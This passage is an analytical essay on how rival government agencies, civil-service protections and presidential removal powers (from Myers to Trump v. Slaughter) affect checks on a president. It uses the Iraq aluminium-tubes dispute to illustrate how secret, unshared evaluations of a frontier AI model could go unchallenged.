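In *Internal Separation of Powers* (2006), Neal Katyal, then a law professor at Georgetown, wanted overlap between agencies for the opposite reason, to restrain the president. He thought Congress had largely stopped checking the president after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and would find it hard to start again. A president can read a vague law broadly, and courts often defer to that reading in foreign affairs. If Congress passes a correction, the president can veto it. As a second-best solution, Katyal proposed building checks into the executive branch itself.

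Katyal proposed giving agencies with different missions a share in the same decisions. The State and Defense Departments, for example, would have to debate a question before it reached the president. Their career staff would need protection to argue freely. He modeled this protection on the Foreign Service, the professional diplomatic corps, where boards that include outsiders decide promotions from written evaluations. Its members can also object to a policy through a Dissent Channel, created in 1971, and the State Department must usually give them a substantive reply within two months. Katyal also wanted a new official, whom the president could remove only for cause, to settle legal disputes between agencies. The president could overrule this official, but might then have to report the decision to Congress.

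One of Katyal's examples shows the weakness of overlap between agencies. During the war on terror, a deputy in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote that the Geneva Conventions did not apply to particular detainees. The State Department's legal adviser strongly disagreed, and Colin Powell, the secretary of state, complained to the White House. The attorney general defended the memo, and the president adopted its view. Either department could give legal advice on the conventions, so the president needed only one favourable opinion.

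Katyal concedes that a strong president has little more trouble with two agencies than with one, and that the White House can leave an agency out. Senior White House officials hid the final details of the plan for military commissions from both Powell and Condoleezza Rice, the president's national security adviser. Katyal proposes a law requiring presidents to consult the relevant agencies when there is time, but he acknowledges that no law can make a president obey them. Under such a law, the State Department, for example, would gain a delay and perhaps a chance to expose the disagreement, but the president could still act without its consent.

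Congress can create a required agency by giving one body sole authority over something the president needs, which is almost the reverse of what Katyal suggests. *The Statutory Separation of Powers* describes how Congress has placed all administrative authority over some subjects in independent, bipartisan bodies to help them resist presidential encroachment. How well this works depends partly on whether the president can dismiss their members. Dividing an AI project among several agencies would help if each had sole authority over a different step, because the president would need all of them. If they shared authority over every step, the president could pick the most willing agency each time.

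Overlap between agencies works much better against a president who wants to prevent something. Katyal mentions that state and federal authorities share organised-crime investigations so that a bribe or political pressure in one place doesn't end the case. The same would apply to a president who wanted to hide a dangerous flaw in a government model. If four agencies had each found the flaw, and each had an 80 percent chance of keeping quiet, it would stay secret only 41 percent of the time. If four agencies could all run the protest search, one of them almost certainly would, but if all four knew about it, the president would probably fail to keep it secret.

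### Civil servants as a counterweight

Rivalry can also exist within an agency. In *An Enduring, Evolving Separation of Powers* (2015), the law professor Jon Michaels argues that three groups share administrative power: the leaders whom presidents appoint, an independent civil service, and the public and organised groups outside government. The New Deal agencies of the 1930s had combined making rules, enforcing them and judging disputes, powers that the Constitution gives to separate branches. In Michaels's account, rivalry among the three groups restored some of that separation.

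A civil service with this kind of independence makes dismissing agency heads less useful to a president, who also needs the career staff to cooperate. Replacing thousands of staff is much harder than replacing four heads. The 59 percent figure is for agencies that do whatever their new heads want. If the career staff at each agency must also cooperate, and do so with probability 0.8 whoever is in charge, the chance that all four agencies carry out the order falls to about 24 percent.

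A refusal can stop a president only while nobody else can do the work. Michaels sees privatisation as the latest threat to the separation of powers, partly because agency leaders can use contractors to sideline their institutional rivals. If the civil servants in a Pentagon office refuse to run the protest search, its head might hire a company to do it. The company could also refuse, but the head could then ask another.

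Michaels's *Separation of Powers and Centripetal Forces* describes power concentrating across three divides: between government and business, between federal and state authorities, and between political appointees and civil servants. In national security, these changes may reinforce one another. Scholars had studied each separately and paid little attention to their combined effect. A federal AI programme that relied on contractors and answered to a few appointees would concentrate power across the first and third divides.

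The civil service has also lost some of its independence. Katyal counted 12 Defense Department posts that required presidential appointment and Senate confirmation in 1947, and 44 in 1999. The law that created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002 weakened job protections for about 170,000 workers. *Fire At Will* (Alexander and Holloway, 2026) describes a recent effort to let administrations dismiss civil servants without cause and replace them with supporters. If it succeeded, a president could replace a reluctant mid-level official much like a reluctant agency head, and the 24 percent would rise back towards 59.

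Michaels, whose book *Constitutional Coup* is about these rivalries, doesn't think voters should decide whether to fund them. In *Concluding Thoughts on Constitutional Coup*, he accepts a critic's worry that the country will underfund them, as it does many things that benefit everyone. He compares them to lawyers for poor defendants, which the Constitution requires the government to provide whether or not the public wants to pay.

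### Competing to comply

Katyal points out that federal law protected civil servants from unfair dismissal but did little to protect their chances of promotion, which often depended on political appointees. He feared a "sycophantic race to the bottom" in which employees seeking promotion put their energy into pleasing those appointees. Whole agencies face a similar temptation, because a new mission brings money, staff and influence, and the president has a large say in which agency gets it.

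An agency may dislike an order but stand to gain a valuable mission by carrying it out. Suppose the mission is worth 1 to the agency and preventing the action is worth 3. If the president can't carry out the action without the agency, it should refuse, because its refusal is certain to prevent the action. But if a rival would take the job with probability 0.8, refusing has only a 0.2 chance of preventing the action, so it is worth 0.6 on average. The agency then does better by complying, even though it dislikes the order as much as before.

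This agency would still refuse if it thought its rival's chance of complying was below two-thirds. So two agencies with the same preferences could both refuse or both comply, each doing what it expects the other to do. The outcome depends largely on whether their officials can talk to each other. A White House adviser who consults the agencies separately, as Ball did with the AI Action Plan, would make it harder for them to learn that they share an objection.

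A president can sometimes put pressure on an agency that has no rival. The government can create one, as it did when it founded a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore. Threatening to take the work away may be enough, since Ting found that a superior who can end an agency's jurisdiction sometimes doesn't need to give two agencies the same work. An agency that fears losing its AI programme might therefore comply even if nobody else can currently run it.

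Some officials will refuse even if they know someone else will do the job. They may think the order is wrong, or fear prosecution under a later administration. A laboratory scientist may worry about never working in the field again. These reasons to refuse remain even when a rival agency is willing, so they can hold back agencies that would otherwise compete for the mission. But if the agencies are interchangeable, the president needs to find only one whose leaders and staff will carry out the order anyway.

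## Who gains from the information and disputes that rivalry produces?

An agency may be unable to stop a presidential order because a rival would carry it out, but it may still know the flaws in the rival's plan and be eager to tell someone. If only the president learns of them, he becomes better informed and so probably stronger. If a congressional committee, an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), a judge or a reporter also learns of them, the president may have to defend the plan to people he does not control.

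### Roosevelt's competing assignments

Franklin Roosevelt is the standard example of a president who gained from rivalry. To relieve unemployment in the 1930s, he had Harold Ickes build public works through the Public Works Administration and Harry Hopkins do much of the same work through a series of relief agencies. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. wrote in *The Coming of the New Deal* (1958) that Roosevelt's favourite technique was to hand out incomplete authority and let jurisdictions overlap.

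Ickes and Hopkins wanted the same money, so each had a reason to tell Roosevelt what the other was doing badly. Neither could settle the boundary between their agencies, so their disputes went up to him. He could choose between their accounts after comparing them with what he had learned from newspapers, letters and friends. Schlesinger admitted that this caused confusion and exasperation among officials below the president, but he thought no other method would so reliably keep the decisions with the president.

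The political scientist Richard Neustadt, in *Presidential Power* (1960), emphasised when disputes reached the president. Roosevelt put people with clashing temperaments in charge of overlapping agencies, and their quarrels reached him while he still had a choice to make. Dwight Eisenhower's staff tended to settle disagreements before he saw them, which Neustadt thought left him among the last in his own office to learn the details. The complaints Ickes and Hopkins made about each other gave Roosevelt more control over both men without giving either of them any control over him.

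*Agencies as Adversaries* (Farber and O'Connell, 2016) describes a similar arrangement in the Obama administration's rules for drone strikes. If the leaders and top lawyers of the agencies on the National Security Council agreed that a strike was lawful and appropriate, the Pentagon or the CIA could go ahead. If they disagreed, or if the target was an American citizen, the president had to decide.

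### Competition between the armed services

Samuel Huntington made a related argument about the military in *The Common Defense* (1961). After the Second World War, the Army, Navy and Air Force disagreed about how to fight the next war, and all three wanted more money than presidents would give them. Because the total budget was limited, each service spent much of its energy attacking the others' claims. Huntington thought this rivalry diverted conflict that might otherwise have set the military as a whole against its civilian leaders.

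The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky argued in *Interservice Competition* (1997) that civilians should encourage rivalry between the military services. His best-known research was on Polaris, the missile that the Navy developed in the 1950s to launch from submarines. The Air Force already had bombers and was planning missiles on land. Naval officers had a strong reason to point out that an enemy could destroy the Air Force's bases, and to offer submarines as an alternative. Civilian leaders therefore learned about a weakness that the Air Force was unlikely to advertise, and got another option. Sapolsky worried that if the services settled their differences in private, civilians would get a single recommendation and little idea of what was wrong with it.

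His argument supports civilian control of the military, but "civilian leaders" include both the president and Congress. The Navy could therefore appeal to Congress in 1949 after the defense secretary cancelled a large aircraft carrier. Naval officers attacked the Air Force's new B-36 bomber before the House Armed Services Committee. The administration removed Admiral Louis Denfeld, the Navy's top officer, soon after he testified. The committee objected to his removal, and the Navy got its large carriers after the Korean War began.

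### Policy as bargaining

In *Bureaucratic Politics* (1972), Graham Allison, a political scientist, and Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, described policy as the result of bargaining among officials who see different sides of a problem and have different interests to protect. They doubted that presidents simply choose among the options agencies give them. The president is the most powerful participant, but he needs the others' support and may give up something on one issue to keep it on another. The bargaining continues after he decides, because the officials who carry out his decision usually have some room to interpret it.

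Halperin's main example was the 1967 decision to build a missile defense. The military chiefs and their allies in the Senate wanted a large system to protect against the Soviet Union. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, wanted none. President Lyndon Johnson approved a small system, which McNamara presented as protection against China. This gave the chiefs a start on what they wanted and avoided an open break with either side. Johnson could have ignored the chiefs more easily if they had not had allies in the Senate.

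Stephen Krasner objected in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) that presidents choose most of the people they bargain with and decide who gets access to them. On this view, agencies shape policy mainly where the president isn't paying attention. Krasner's objection is strongest when a dispute stays inside the executive branch. Ronald Reagan's staff, for example, went ahead with the Iran-Contra arms sales although the secretaries of state and defense both opposed them. The objection is weaker in Johnson's case because senators were involved, and he could not choose them as he could his defense secretary.

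### Agencies and their allies in Congress

Farber and O'Connell point out that presidents and Congress both create rival agencies. A president may want competition because it makes agencies work harder and brings him information. Congress may create rivals to keep an agency close to the White House from becoming too powerful, or because it knows less than the president and wants several sources of information. Often, rival agencies arise because congressional committees have overlapping jurisdictions and each wants part of the work for an agency it oversees.

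These ties can change what the government does. The federal commission that licenses hydroelectric dams must consult wildlife agencies and give reasons if it rejects their advice. The main committee overseeing the commission had no interest in adding environmental duties, but a subcommittee with a powerful chairman forced the requirement through. According to a study that Farber and O'Connell cite, the wildlife agencies then took part in many licensing cases and affected the results.

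Congress has also used an agency against a president on national security. It required the defense secretary to certify that strict security conditions had been met before the government could release most detainees from Guantánamo Bay. Obama usually sided with the State Department, which wanted to release them. A former State Department official compared negotiating with the Pentagon to "punching a pillow", because its representatives raised no objections in meetings and then nothing happened. This resistance contributed to Obama's decision to dismiss Chuck Hagel as defense secretary, and Obama personally rebuked Hagel's successor. The prison was still open when Obama left office, partly because Congress had also barred him from moving detainees to the United States.

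An agency's objection can help a court too. In 2011 the head of the Food and Drug Administration concluded that an emergency contraceptive was safe to sell without a prescription to buyers of any age. The health secretary ordered her to refuse approval, and President Obama supported the order. A federal judge later used evidence of this disagreement to find improper political influence, and ordered the agency to allow the sales. The judge could do this only because somebody had sued and the disagreement had become public.

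Inspectors general can also reveal information from inside an agency. They make reports that Congress requires and can start their own investigations, which often attract press coverage. But they and other internal critics usually cannot stop a policy themselves. Farber and O'Connell say their value as a check depends on getting the attention of somebody with more power, such as Congress or a court.

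In *The Architecture of Smart Intelligence*, O'Connell (2006) applied this reasoning to the spy agencies. She argued that duplication can make them work harder and correct one another's mistakes, and that it may matter more when one party controls both Congress and the White House. Congress then has less reason to look for the president's errors, so a rival agency may be the only one looking. But the 9/11 Commission noted that duplicated analysis put extra demands on the NSA and other overstretched collectors of intelligence. It also found that poor cooperation between intelligence agencies had damaged national security.

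### The aluminium tubes

In early 2001 American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of high-strength aluminium. Each was 900 millimetres long and 81 millimetres across, with walls 3.3 millimetres thick. Iraq could have used them as casings for small artillery rockets or in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed to produce material for a bomb.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) traces the dispute from its first days. On April 10 the CIA wrote that the tubes had little use except in enriching uranium. The Energy Department's specialists studied the same evidence and disagreed the next day, and within a month they had found what turned out to be the right explanation. Iraq already made an 81-millimetre rocket from similar tubes, and had 160,000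 of them in 1989. For a centrifuge, the tubes were too narrow and their walls about three times too thick.

The CIA kept its position, and its analysts largely controlled what senior officials read. Between July 2001 and July 2002 the agency wrote at least nine more assessments of the tubes. Most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts at other agencies couldn't challenge them. The Army's experts on ground weapons supported the CIA, but their rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket.

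How much the president knew is unclear. George Tenet, who led both the CIA and the wider intelligence community, testified that he learned of the dispute only in mid-September 2002. The Senate committee concluded that until then he could have given President George W. Bush only the CIA's view, but the White House had refused to show the committee the president's daily intelligence briefings. The WMD Commission, appointed by the president, did see briefing articles on Iraq's weapons. Its *Case Study* describes the CIA telling senior policymakers that agencies disagreed, while stressing that all of them thought the tubes *could* work in centrifuges. Some senior officials probably knew about the dispute but not how strong the Energy Department's case was.

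In September 2002 members of the Senate committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence community's formal joint judgement. This forced the agencies to put their disagreement on paper. Their positions in the October estimate were:

| Agency | What were the tubes for? | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | Centrifuges | Yes, and the tubes were compelling evidence |
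| NSA and the Pentagon's imagery agency | Centrifuges | Yes |
| Energy Department | Probably rockets | Yes, on other evidence |
| State Department's intelligence bureau | Probably rockets | The evidence was inadequate |

The estimate presented the centrifuge theory as the view of "most agencies" and included both dissenting departments' explanations. The count was fair, but it poorly reflected expertise because one of the dissenters, the Energy Department, was the government's main source of nuclear knowledge.

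The department also weakened its own dissent by agreeing that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. It relied partly on reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. The CIA later withdrew those reports because they came from forged documents. The department's analyst at the meeting told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding. The commission found no evidence of political pressure on analysts, but the remark suggests that a department may hold back without anybody telling it to.

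By then the administration had taken the centrifuge theory to the public. On September 8 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on television that the tubes were only really suited to nuclear weapons programmes. Five days later the *New York Times* reported that agencies disagreed, but an administration official assured the paper that the best experts, at laboratories like Oak Ridge, supported the CIA. Energy Department officials, including the head of intelligence at Oak Ridge, later told the Senate committee that the vast majority of the department's scientists disagreed with the CIA. A public version of the estimate mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but it didn't name their agencies, so readers couldn't tell that these specialists included the government's centrifuge experts.

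Members of Congress could read the classified dissents, but both chambers still voted for war on October 10 and 11. In January, Bush cited the tubes in his State of the Union address without mentioning any disagreement. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, acknowledged the disagreement at the United Nations in February but argued for the centrifuge theory, which his own department's intelligence bureau disputed. Arms Control Today's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* concluded that administration officials had played down the two departments' dissents.

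Even with the dissents on record, the CIA could leave its rivals out of later work. In December it sent the president a "U.S. analysis" of Iraq's weapons declaration that the Energy and State Departments had no chance to review. The analysis criticised Iraq for not explaining the tubes and omitted both dissents. A State Department analyst complained, but the talking points at the end of the month omitted them again.

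The CIA also hired contractors to spin the tubes at high speed, without involving the Energy Department. A CIA analyst later explained why to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence: "Because we funded it. It was our testing." The contractors' January 2003 report described five tests, in one of which a tube ran for two hours at 90,000 revolutions per minute, about the speed a centrifuge would need. In May, after the United States had invaded Iraq, the CIA responded to questions from Energy Department analysts by correcting the figures to 31 tests and a successful run of 65 minutes. The Energy Department thought the results showed that the tubes were too weak to run at that speed for years.

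International inspectors had no stake in the dispute between American agencies. In early 2003 they found 13,000 finished rockets in Iraq, made from older tubes of the same kind. They also found paperwork explaining why Iraq had asked for such precise dimensions, a request the CIA had treated as a sign of nuclear use. On March 7, less than two weeks before the invasion began, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a centrifuge project.

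American investigators in Iraq after the war also concluded that the tubes were for rockets. In 2004 the Senate committee found that the prewar intelligence had pointed to the same conclusion. The WMD Commission reported in 2005 that the CIA had still not published a reassessment, although its analysts had changed their minds.

These inquiries concentrated on the intelligence agencies. The Senate committee postponed comparing leaders' public statements with the intelligence and finished that work only in June 2008, according to Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*. It found that several specific claims about Iraq's weapons had lacked support at the time. In a Senate speech that the Federation of American Scientists republished, the committee's chairman, Jay Rockefeller, complained that officials had omitted the Energy and State Department disagreements. Most Republicans on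 the committee opposed the report, which called for no further investigation or sanction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney*. Bush had by then won re-election and had seven months left in office.

The dispute exposed an error, but too late to restrain the president. Before the war, Bush's officials could still use whichever agency's view suited them. Later investigators were able to measure the CIA's judgement against the Energy Department's early dissent.

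### Secret AI evaluations

The same thing could happen with tests of a frontier model, and secrecy would make it more likely. Suppose the NSA finds that a model breaks into a practice network in 3 of 50 attempts. An Energy Department laboratory gives the same model more time and better software tools, and it succeeds in 30 of 50. The NSA's result makes the model look fairly safe to release, while the laboratory's suggests that the government should wait.

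A president who receives both reports can ask the two agencies to explain the difference, as Roosevelt might have done with Ickes and Hopkins. He can also choose which result to cite. If he wants the model released, his staff can announce that the NSA tested it and found little danger, or they can cite the laboratory if he wants to keep it from the public.

Anybody else would have more trouble finding the mistake. The Energy Department's analysts knew the tubes' dimensions, so they could compare the tubes with Iraq's rockets without the CIA's help. They also contacted the designer of a centrifuge that the CIA had compared with the tubes, and he confirmed that its walls were much thinner than the tubes'. A rival tester of an AI model would need access to the same version of the model, the instructions and tools that the first tester gave it, and full records of what it did. With only the final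 score, the laboratory could not tell whether the NSA had found a real limit or just stopped too early.

The three agencies that share the hacking benchmark under Executive Order 14409 might disagree. But only the NSA director applies the "covered frontier model" label, and other agencies may have to rely on the NSA's account of its tests. The Energy Department was in a similar position when the CIA ran its spin tests.

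There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Published test details could help attackers, and developers could train a model to do well on the published questions. Members of Congress with access to classified material could still read a dissent, as they could in 2002, but they would have to know there was a second test to ask about. They would also have trouble discussing the dissent in public or asking outside experts whether it was right.

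## What legal power does a president have over rival agencies?

By law, presidents have much more power over an agency's leaders than over its staff, money and duties. If the NSA's director refused to supply records for the protest search, the president could remove the director the same day. Trump removed General Timothy Haugh from that post in April 2025, and no law required him to give a reason. A president would find it harder to dismiss the career lawyers who thought the search unlawful, to pay for it with money Congress had set aside for something else, or to give the Pentagon a duty that Congress had given the Energy Department. Since 2025 the Trump administration has tried to extend presidential power beyond agency leaders, especially to staff.

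### Article II and unitary executive theory

Article II of the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to a president, who must "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". It sets out how officers are appointed, but mentions only impeachment as a way to remove them. Supporters of unitary executive theory fill this gap by inferring that if all executive power belongs to one person, that person must be able to control everyone who uses it.

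In its weak form, the theory lets the president supervise and dismiss the people who run agencies. Congress can still decide which agencies exist and what they do. It can also protect lower-ranking staff from dismissal, because the president controls them through their bosses. In its strong form, the president may dismiss anyone who exercises executive power, however junior, and may personally make decisions that a law assigns to a subordinate. The Trump administration has argued for something close to the strong form. In *Reply Brief for the Petitioners*, Sauer (2025), the government's chief advocate at the Supreme Court, argued that the president's removal power isn't limited to officers who exercise the president's exclusive constitutional powers.

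Both forms concern who controls executive power, not how much of it there is. Someone who accepts the strong form can still think that a statute forbids the protest search. On that view, the president could dismiss every official who refused to run the search but still could not lawfully go ahead with it.

### From Myers to Trump v. Slaughter

The Supreme Court's first major ruling on the president's power to remove officials was *Myers v. United States* (1926). Woodrow Wilson had fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 law required. The Court held that the law was unconstitutional. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, reasoned that presidents can't execute the laws alone and must be able to remove helpers for whom they can no longer be responsible.

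Nine years later the Court limited that principle. Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although the law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) the Court ruled against Roosevelt because it considered the commission's work partly legislative and partly judicial rather than executive. Congress later gave the members of dozens of other commissions similar protection.

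The Court began narrowing this exception in 2010. In *Seila Law* (2020) it struck down the rule protecting the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's single director from dismissal at will. It still recognised two exceptions to the president's power to dismiss at will, one for expert commissions without substantial executive power and one for "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official and have limited duties.

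In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not cite any of the grounds for removal listed in the statute, and told them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the commissioners' protection from removal violates the separation of powers, and overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, and that all of this is executive power. He concluded that anyone under the president's "general administrative control" must be removable at will.

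The ruling applies directly only to the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), expects similar removal protections to fall at other commissions with executive power. The justices did not define the outer limits of executive power, left aside specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court, and did not expressly address inferior officers. The Court treated the Federal Reserve, the central bank, separately because of its history. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5–4 the same day, it let Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, stay in office while her lawsuit continued. Bomboy (2026) explains in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* that the administration had not given her a chance to argue her case before dismissing her.

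In her dissent in *Slaughter*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that the Constitution contains no general rule about removal and that the founders' views varied much more than the majority described. She also predicted chaos in the lower courts over which officials the ruling covers.

### Why the ruling changes little for the main AI agencies

Most of the officials who matter for a national AI project never had the protection from removal that Slaughter lost. The defense, energy and commerce secretaries, the attorney general, the Director of National Intelligence and the CIA director serve at the president's pleasure. The NSA director is a military officer, whom the president can remove from the post but ordinarily can't expel from the armed forces without a court-martial. The FBI director's term is capped at ten years, but the president can end it sooner, as happened to James Comey in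 2017.

Congress mostly used protected commissions to regulate private business, but from 1946 a five-member atomic energy commission ran nuclear weapons development. The president could remove its members only for the same three reasons as an FTC commissioner. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, and its weapons work eventually passed to the Energy Department, whose secretary has no such protection.

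*Slaughter* matters for agencies with a peripheral role in AI policy. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, for example, handles some of the rules for connecting large data centres to the electricity grid, and its members' protection from removal now looks doubtful. The ruling also makes it harder for Congress to create an independent AI regulator. Katyal's protected referee for legal disputes between agencies would face the same objection unless the courts treated the referee as an inferior officer.

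### Dismissing and reclassifying civil servants

Under the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, an agency can remove most career civil servants only "for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service", and must first give them notice and a chance to respond. They can usually appeal a removal to the Merit Systems Protection Board.

The administration has claimed that Article II lets it ignore these rules for inferior officers, who include many federal prosecutors and immigration judges. In July 2025 it fired Maurene Comey, a Manhattan prosecutor and James Comey's daughter, in an email that cited only Article II and "the laws of the United States". In October 2026 a federal district judge ruled the firing illegal in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (Furman, 2026). The judge held that Supreme Court decisions going back nearly two centuries let Congress restrict the removal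 of inferior officers, and that a lower court could not treat recent rulings as having overturned them.

Another judge had reached a similar conclusion in July about Mary Comans, who had managed about 450 staff as chief financial officer of the federal disaster agency. He relied on *United States v. Perkins*, an 1886 decision about a naval cadet engineer. In *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*, Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026) think this ruling fits the Court's reasoning about presidential control, because an inferior officer has a boss who can overrule her and whom the president can dismiss.

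But legal victories like Comey's may come too late to restrain a president. Hers took 15 months, and Furman awarded her back pay and retroactive reinstatement only up to December 20, 2025, by which time he inferred she had taken another job. If the White House needed a reluctant official out of the way for a few weeks, the prospect of a similar ruling might not deter it.

The board that normally hears appeals has also become less independent. The day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court left in place a ruling that the president can fire its members at will. In March the board had already decided, in a case brought by two immigration judges, that the attorney general could dismiss inferior officers without restriction. *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the full Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews the board's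 decisions, agreed to take that case. *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge* (Wagner, 2026) reported on December 4 that another dismissed immigration judge could pursue a case.

Intelligence staff generally have less protection than other civil servants. The CIA director may dismiss any employee when he considers it in the national interest. The defense secretary has a similar power over Pentagon intelligence staff, including the NSA's, if the normal procedures would endanger national security. Courts still sometimes intervene. *Federal Court Block Trump Administration DEI Firings Just Days After Related SCOTUS* (Chalfant, July 2026) reported that a federal court had blocked the firing of 19 intelligence officers connected with diversity programmes.

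The administration has also reclassified some civil servants in career jobs that influence policy, putting them in a new category called Schedule Policy/Career. Under the final rule, which GovInfo published, the usual removal procedures no longer protect them and they lose the right to appeal. They also can't take complaints of whistleblower retaliation to the Office of Special Counsel, an outside agency. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* reports that their own agencies will handle these complaints instead.

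On June 3, 2026, Trump ordered the transfer of about 8,000 employees to Schedule Policy/Career. Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, found more than 4,800 positions on the list. The Defense Department had the most, and Commerce was among the top five. E&E News' *Trump rattles federal workforce with latest order* reported that the list also included Energy Department jobs. The White House budget office, with a workforce of only 518, had 137 positions on the list. The administration had estimated that 50,000 people would lose protection, and Bednar suspects that it started with a smaller, more senior group to improve its chances in court.

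The administration justifies the change partly as a way to deal with poor performers. The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* cites surveys in which only a quarter of federal supervisors thought they could remove a serious underperformer, and states that agencies will still fill the jobs on merit. Opponents argue that the president has no authority to take away protections that Congress granted. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) made this argument three weeks after the order. Another lawsuit is in federal court in Maryland, according to FEDagent's *Federal Workforce Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into Schedule Policy/Career*. The transfers have already gone ahead, so a Pentagon manager on the list who objected to the protest search could lose her job long before a court decided whether she belonged on it.

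### The inspectors general dismissed in 2025

Congress gave inspectors general weaker protection from dismissal than it had given FTC commissioners. A president can dismiss an inspector general for any reason, but must give Congress a detailed explanation 30 days in advance. The delay gives committees time to ask what the inspector general was investigating.

On January 24, 2025, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without giving this notice. They received identical two-sentence emails that referred to "changing priorities". The dismissals covered all but two of the cabinet departments, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. Shane (2025) reported in *VA, DOD oversight questioned after Trump inspector general firings* that the Pentagon's inspector general was among those dismissed. The Energy and Commerce Departments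 also lost theirs.

Eight of the inspectors general sued. In February, Judge Ana Reyes refused their request for emergency relief on the day they filed it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. In September she wrote that it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, according to Government Executive (2025), but she didn't reinstate them. She did not consider losing 30 days of work an irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). The president could have removed them lawfully after the notice period, so the law had guaranteed them little more than another month in office.

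By the time Reyes ruled, the president had controlled who filled these posts for eight months. A new inspector general may still investigate the president's use of AI, but will know that the president fired the previous one.

### Orders, money, secrets and legal opinions

Presidents can often get an agency to cooperate without dismissing anybody, by giving its head an order, but lawyers disagree about how far this power extends. If Congress has authorised "the secretary" to decide something, the president may have to persuade the secretary or find a new one. In *Presidential Administration* (2001), Elena Kagan, then a law professor and now a Supreme Court justice, argued that such laws normally let the president direct the secretary's decision. Other scholars think Congress names the secretary because it wants the secretary to decide.

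If the secretary resigns over the order, the president doesn't have to wait for the Senate to confirm a successor. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 lets the president temporarily fill the job with the deputy, a Senate-confirmed official from any other agency, or a senior employee of the same agency. The acting official can usually serve for 210 days, or longer if a nomination is pending. In November 2018 Jeff Sessions resigned as attorney general at Trump's request, and Trump passed over the deputy attorney general to appoint Sessions's chief of staff, Matthew Whitaker. Lawyers dispute whether a president can use the act after firing an official, which gives the White House a reason to ask for a resignation.

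An agency also depends on the White House budget office. By law, agency officials can't ask Congress for more money than the president has requested unless Congress invites them to. The office releases appropriated money in instalments and can attach conditions. An energy secretary who resisted a White House AI programme might therefore have trouble getting money for an unrelated laboratory project.

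Presidents can sideline individual officials through control of security clearances. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board couldn't review the Navy's reasons for denying a clearance to a worker at a submarine base. The Court traced control of secret information mainly to the president's role as commander-in-chief. In August 2025 the director of national intelligence revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials at Trump's direction, including Vinh Nguyen, a senior data scientist at the NSA who worked on AI. Officials who lose their clearances may keep their civil-service status, but they can't do classified work.

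When agencies disagree about the law, the attorney general usually settles the question within the executive branch. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel writes most of the opinions that do this, and agencies treat them as binding. Trump reinforced the practice in a February 2025 order that made his and the attorney general's legal interpretations controlling for all executive branch employees. Officials who follow an opinion also have some protection from later prosecution, since prosecutors would have to charge them for relying on the government's own advice. The attorney general's approval of the protest search would therefore reassure anyone willing to carry it out. Courts don't have to follow these opinions, but they can rule on the question only if somebody brings a case.

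### What presidents can't order

The Supreme Court ruled in 1838 that some official duties are beyond the president's control. Congress had instructed the postmaster general, Amos Kendall, to pay mail contractors whatever a Treasury official found they were owed. Kendall, an ally of President Andrew Jackson, paid only part of it. In *Kendall v. United States*, the Court ordered him to pay the rest, and rejected the idea that the president's duty to see laws carried out included a power to stop officials from carrying them out. But the law gave Kendall no choice about the amount. Most of the powers that agencies would use in a national AI project involve judgement, and the president has far more influence over how those are used.

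Presidents also can't move a duty that Congress has assigned to a department. Their last general authority to reorganise departments expired in 1984, so an order could not transfer export licensing to the Pentagon. But under the Export Control Reform Act, the commerce secretary administers these controls on the president's behalf, which gives the secretary a weak basis for defying him. A president can also leave a department's duties in place and cut the staff who perform them. In July 2025 the Supreme Court let the Education Department go ahead with nearly 1,400 layoffs while a lawsuit continued.

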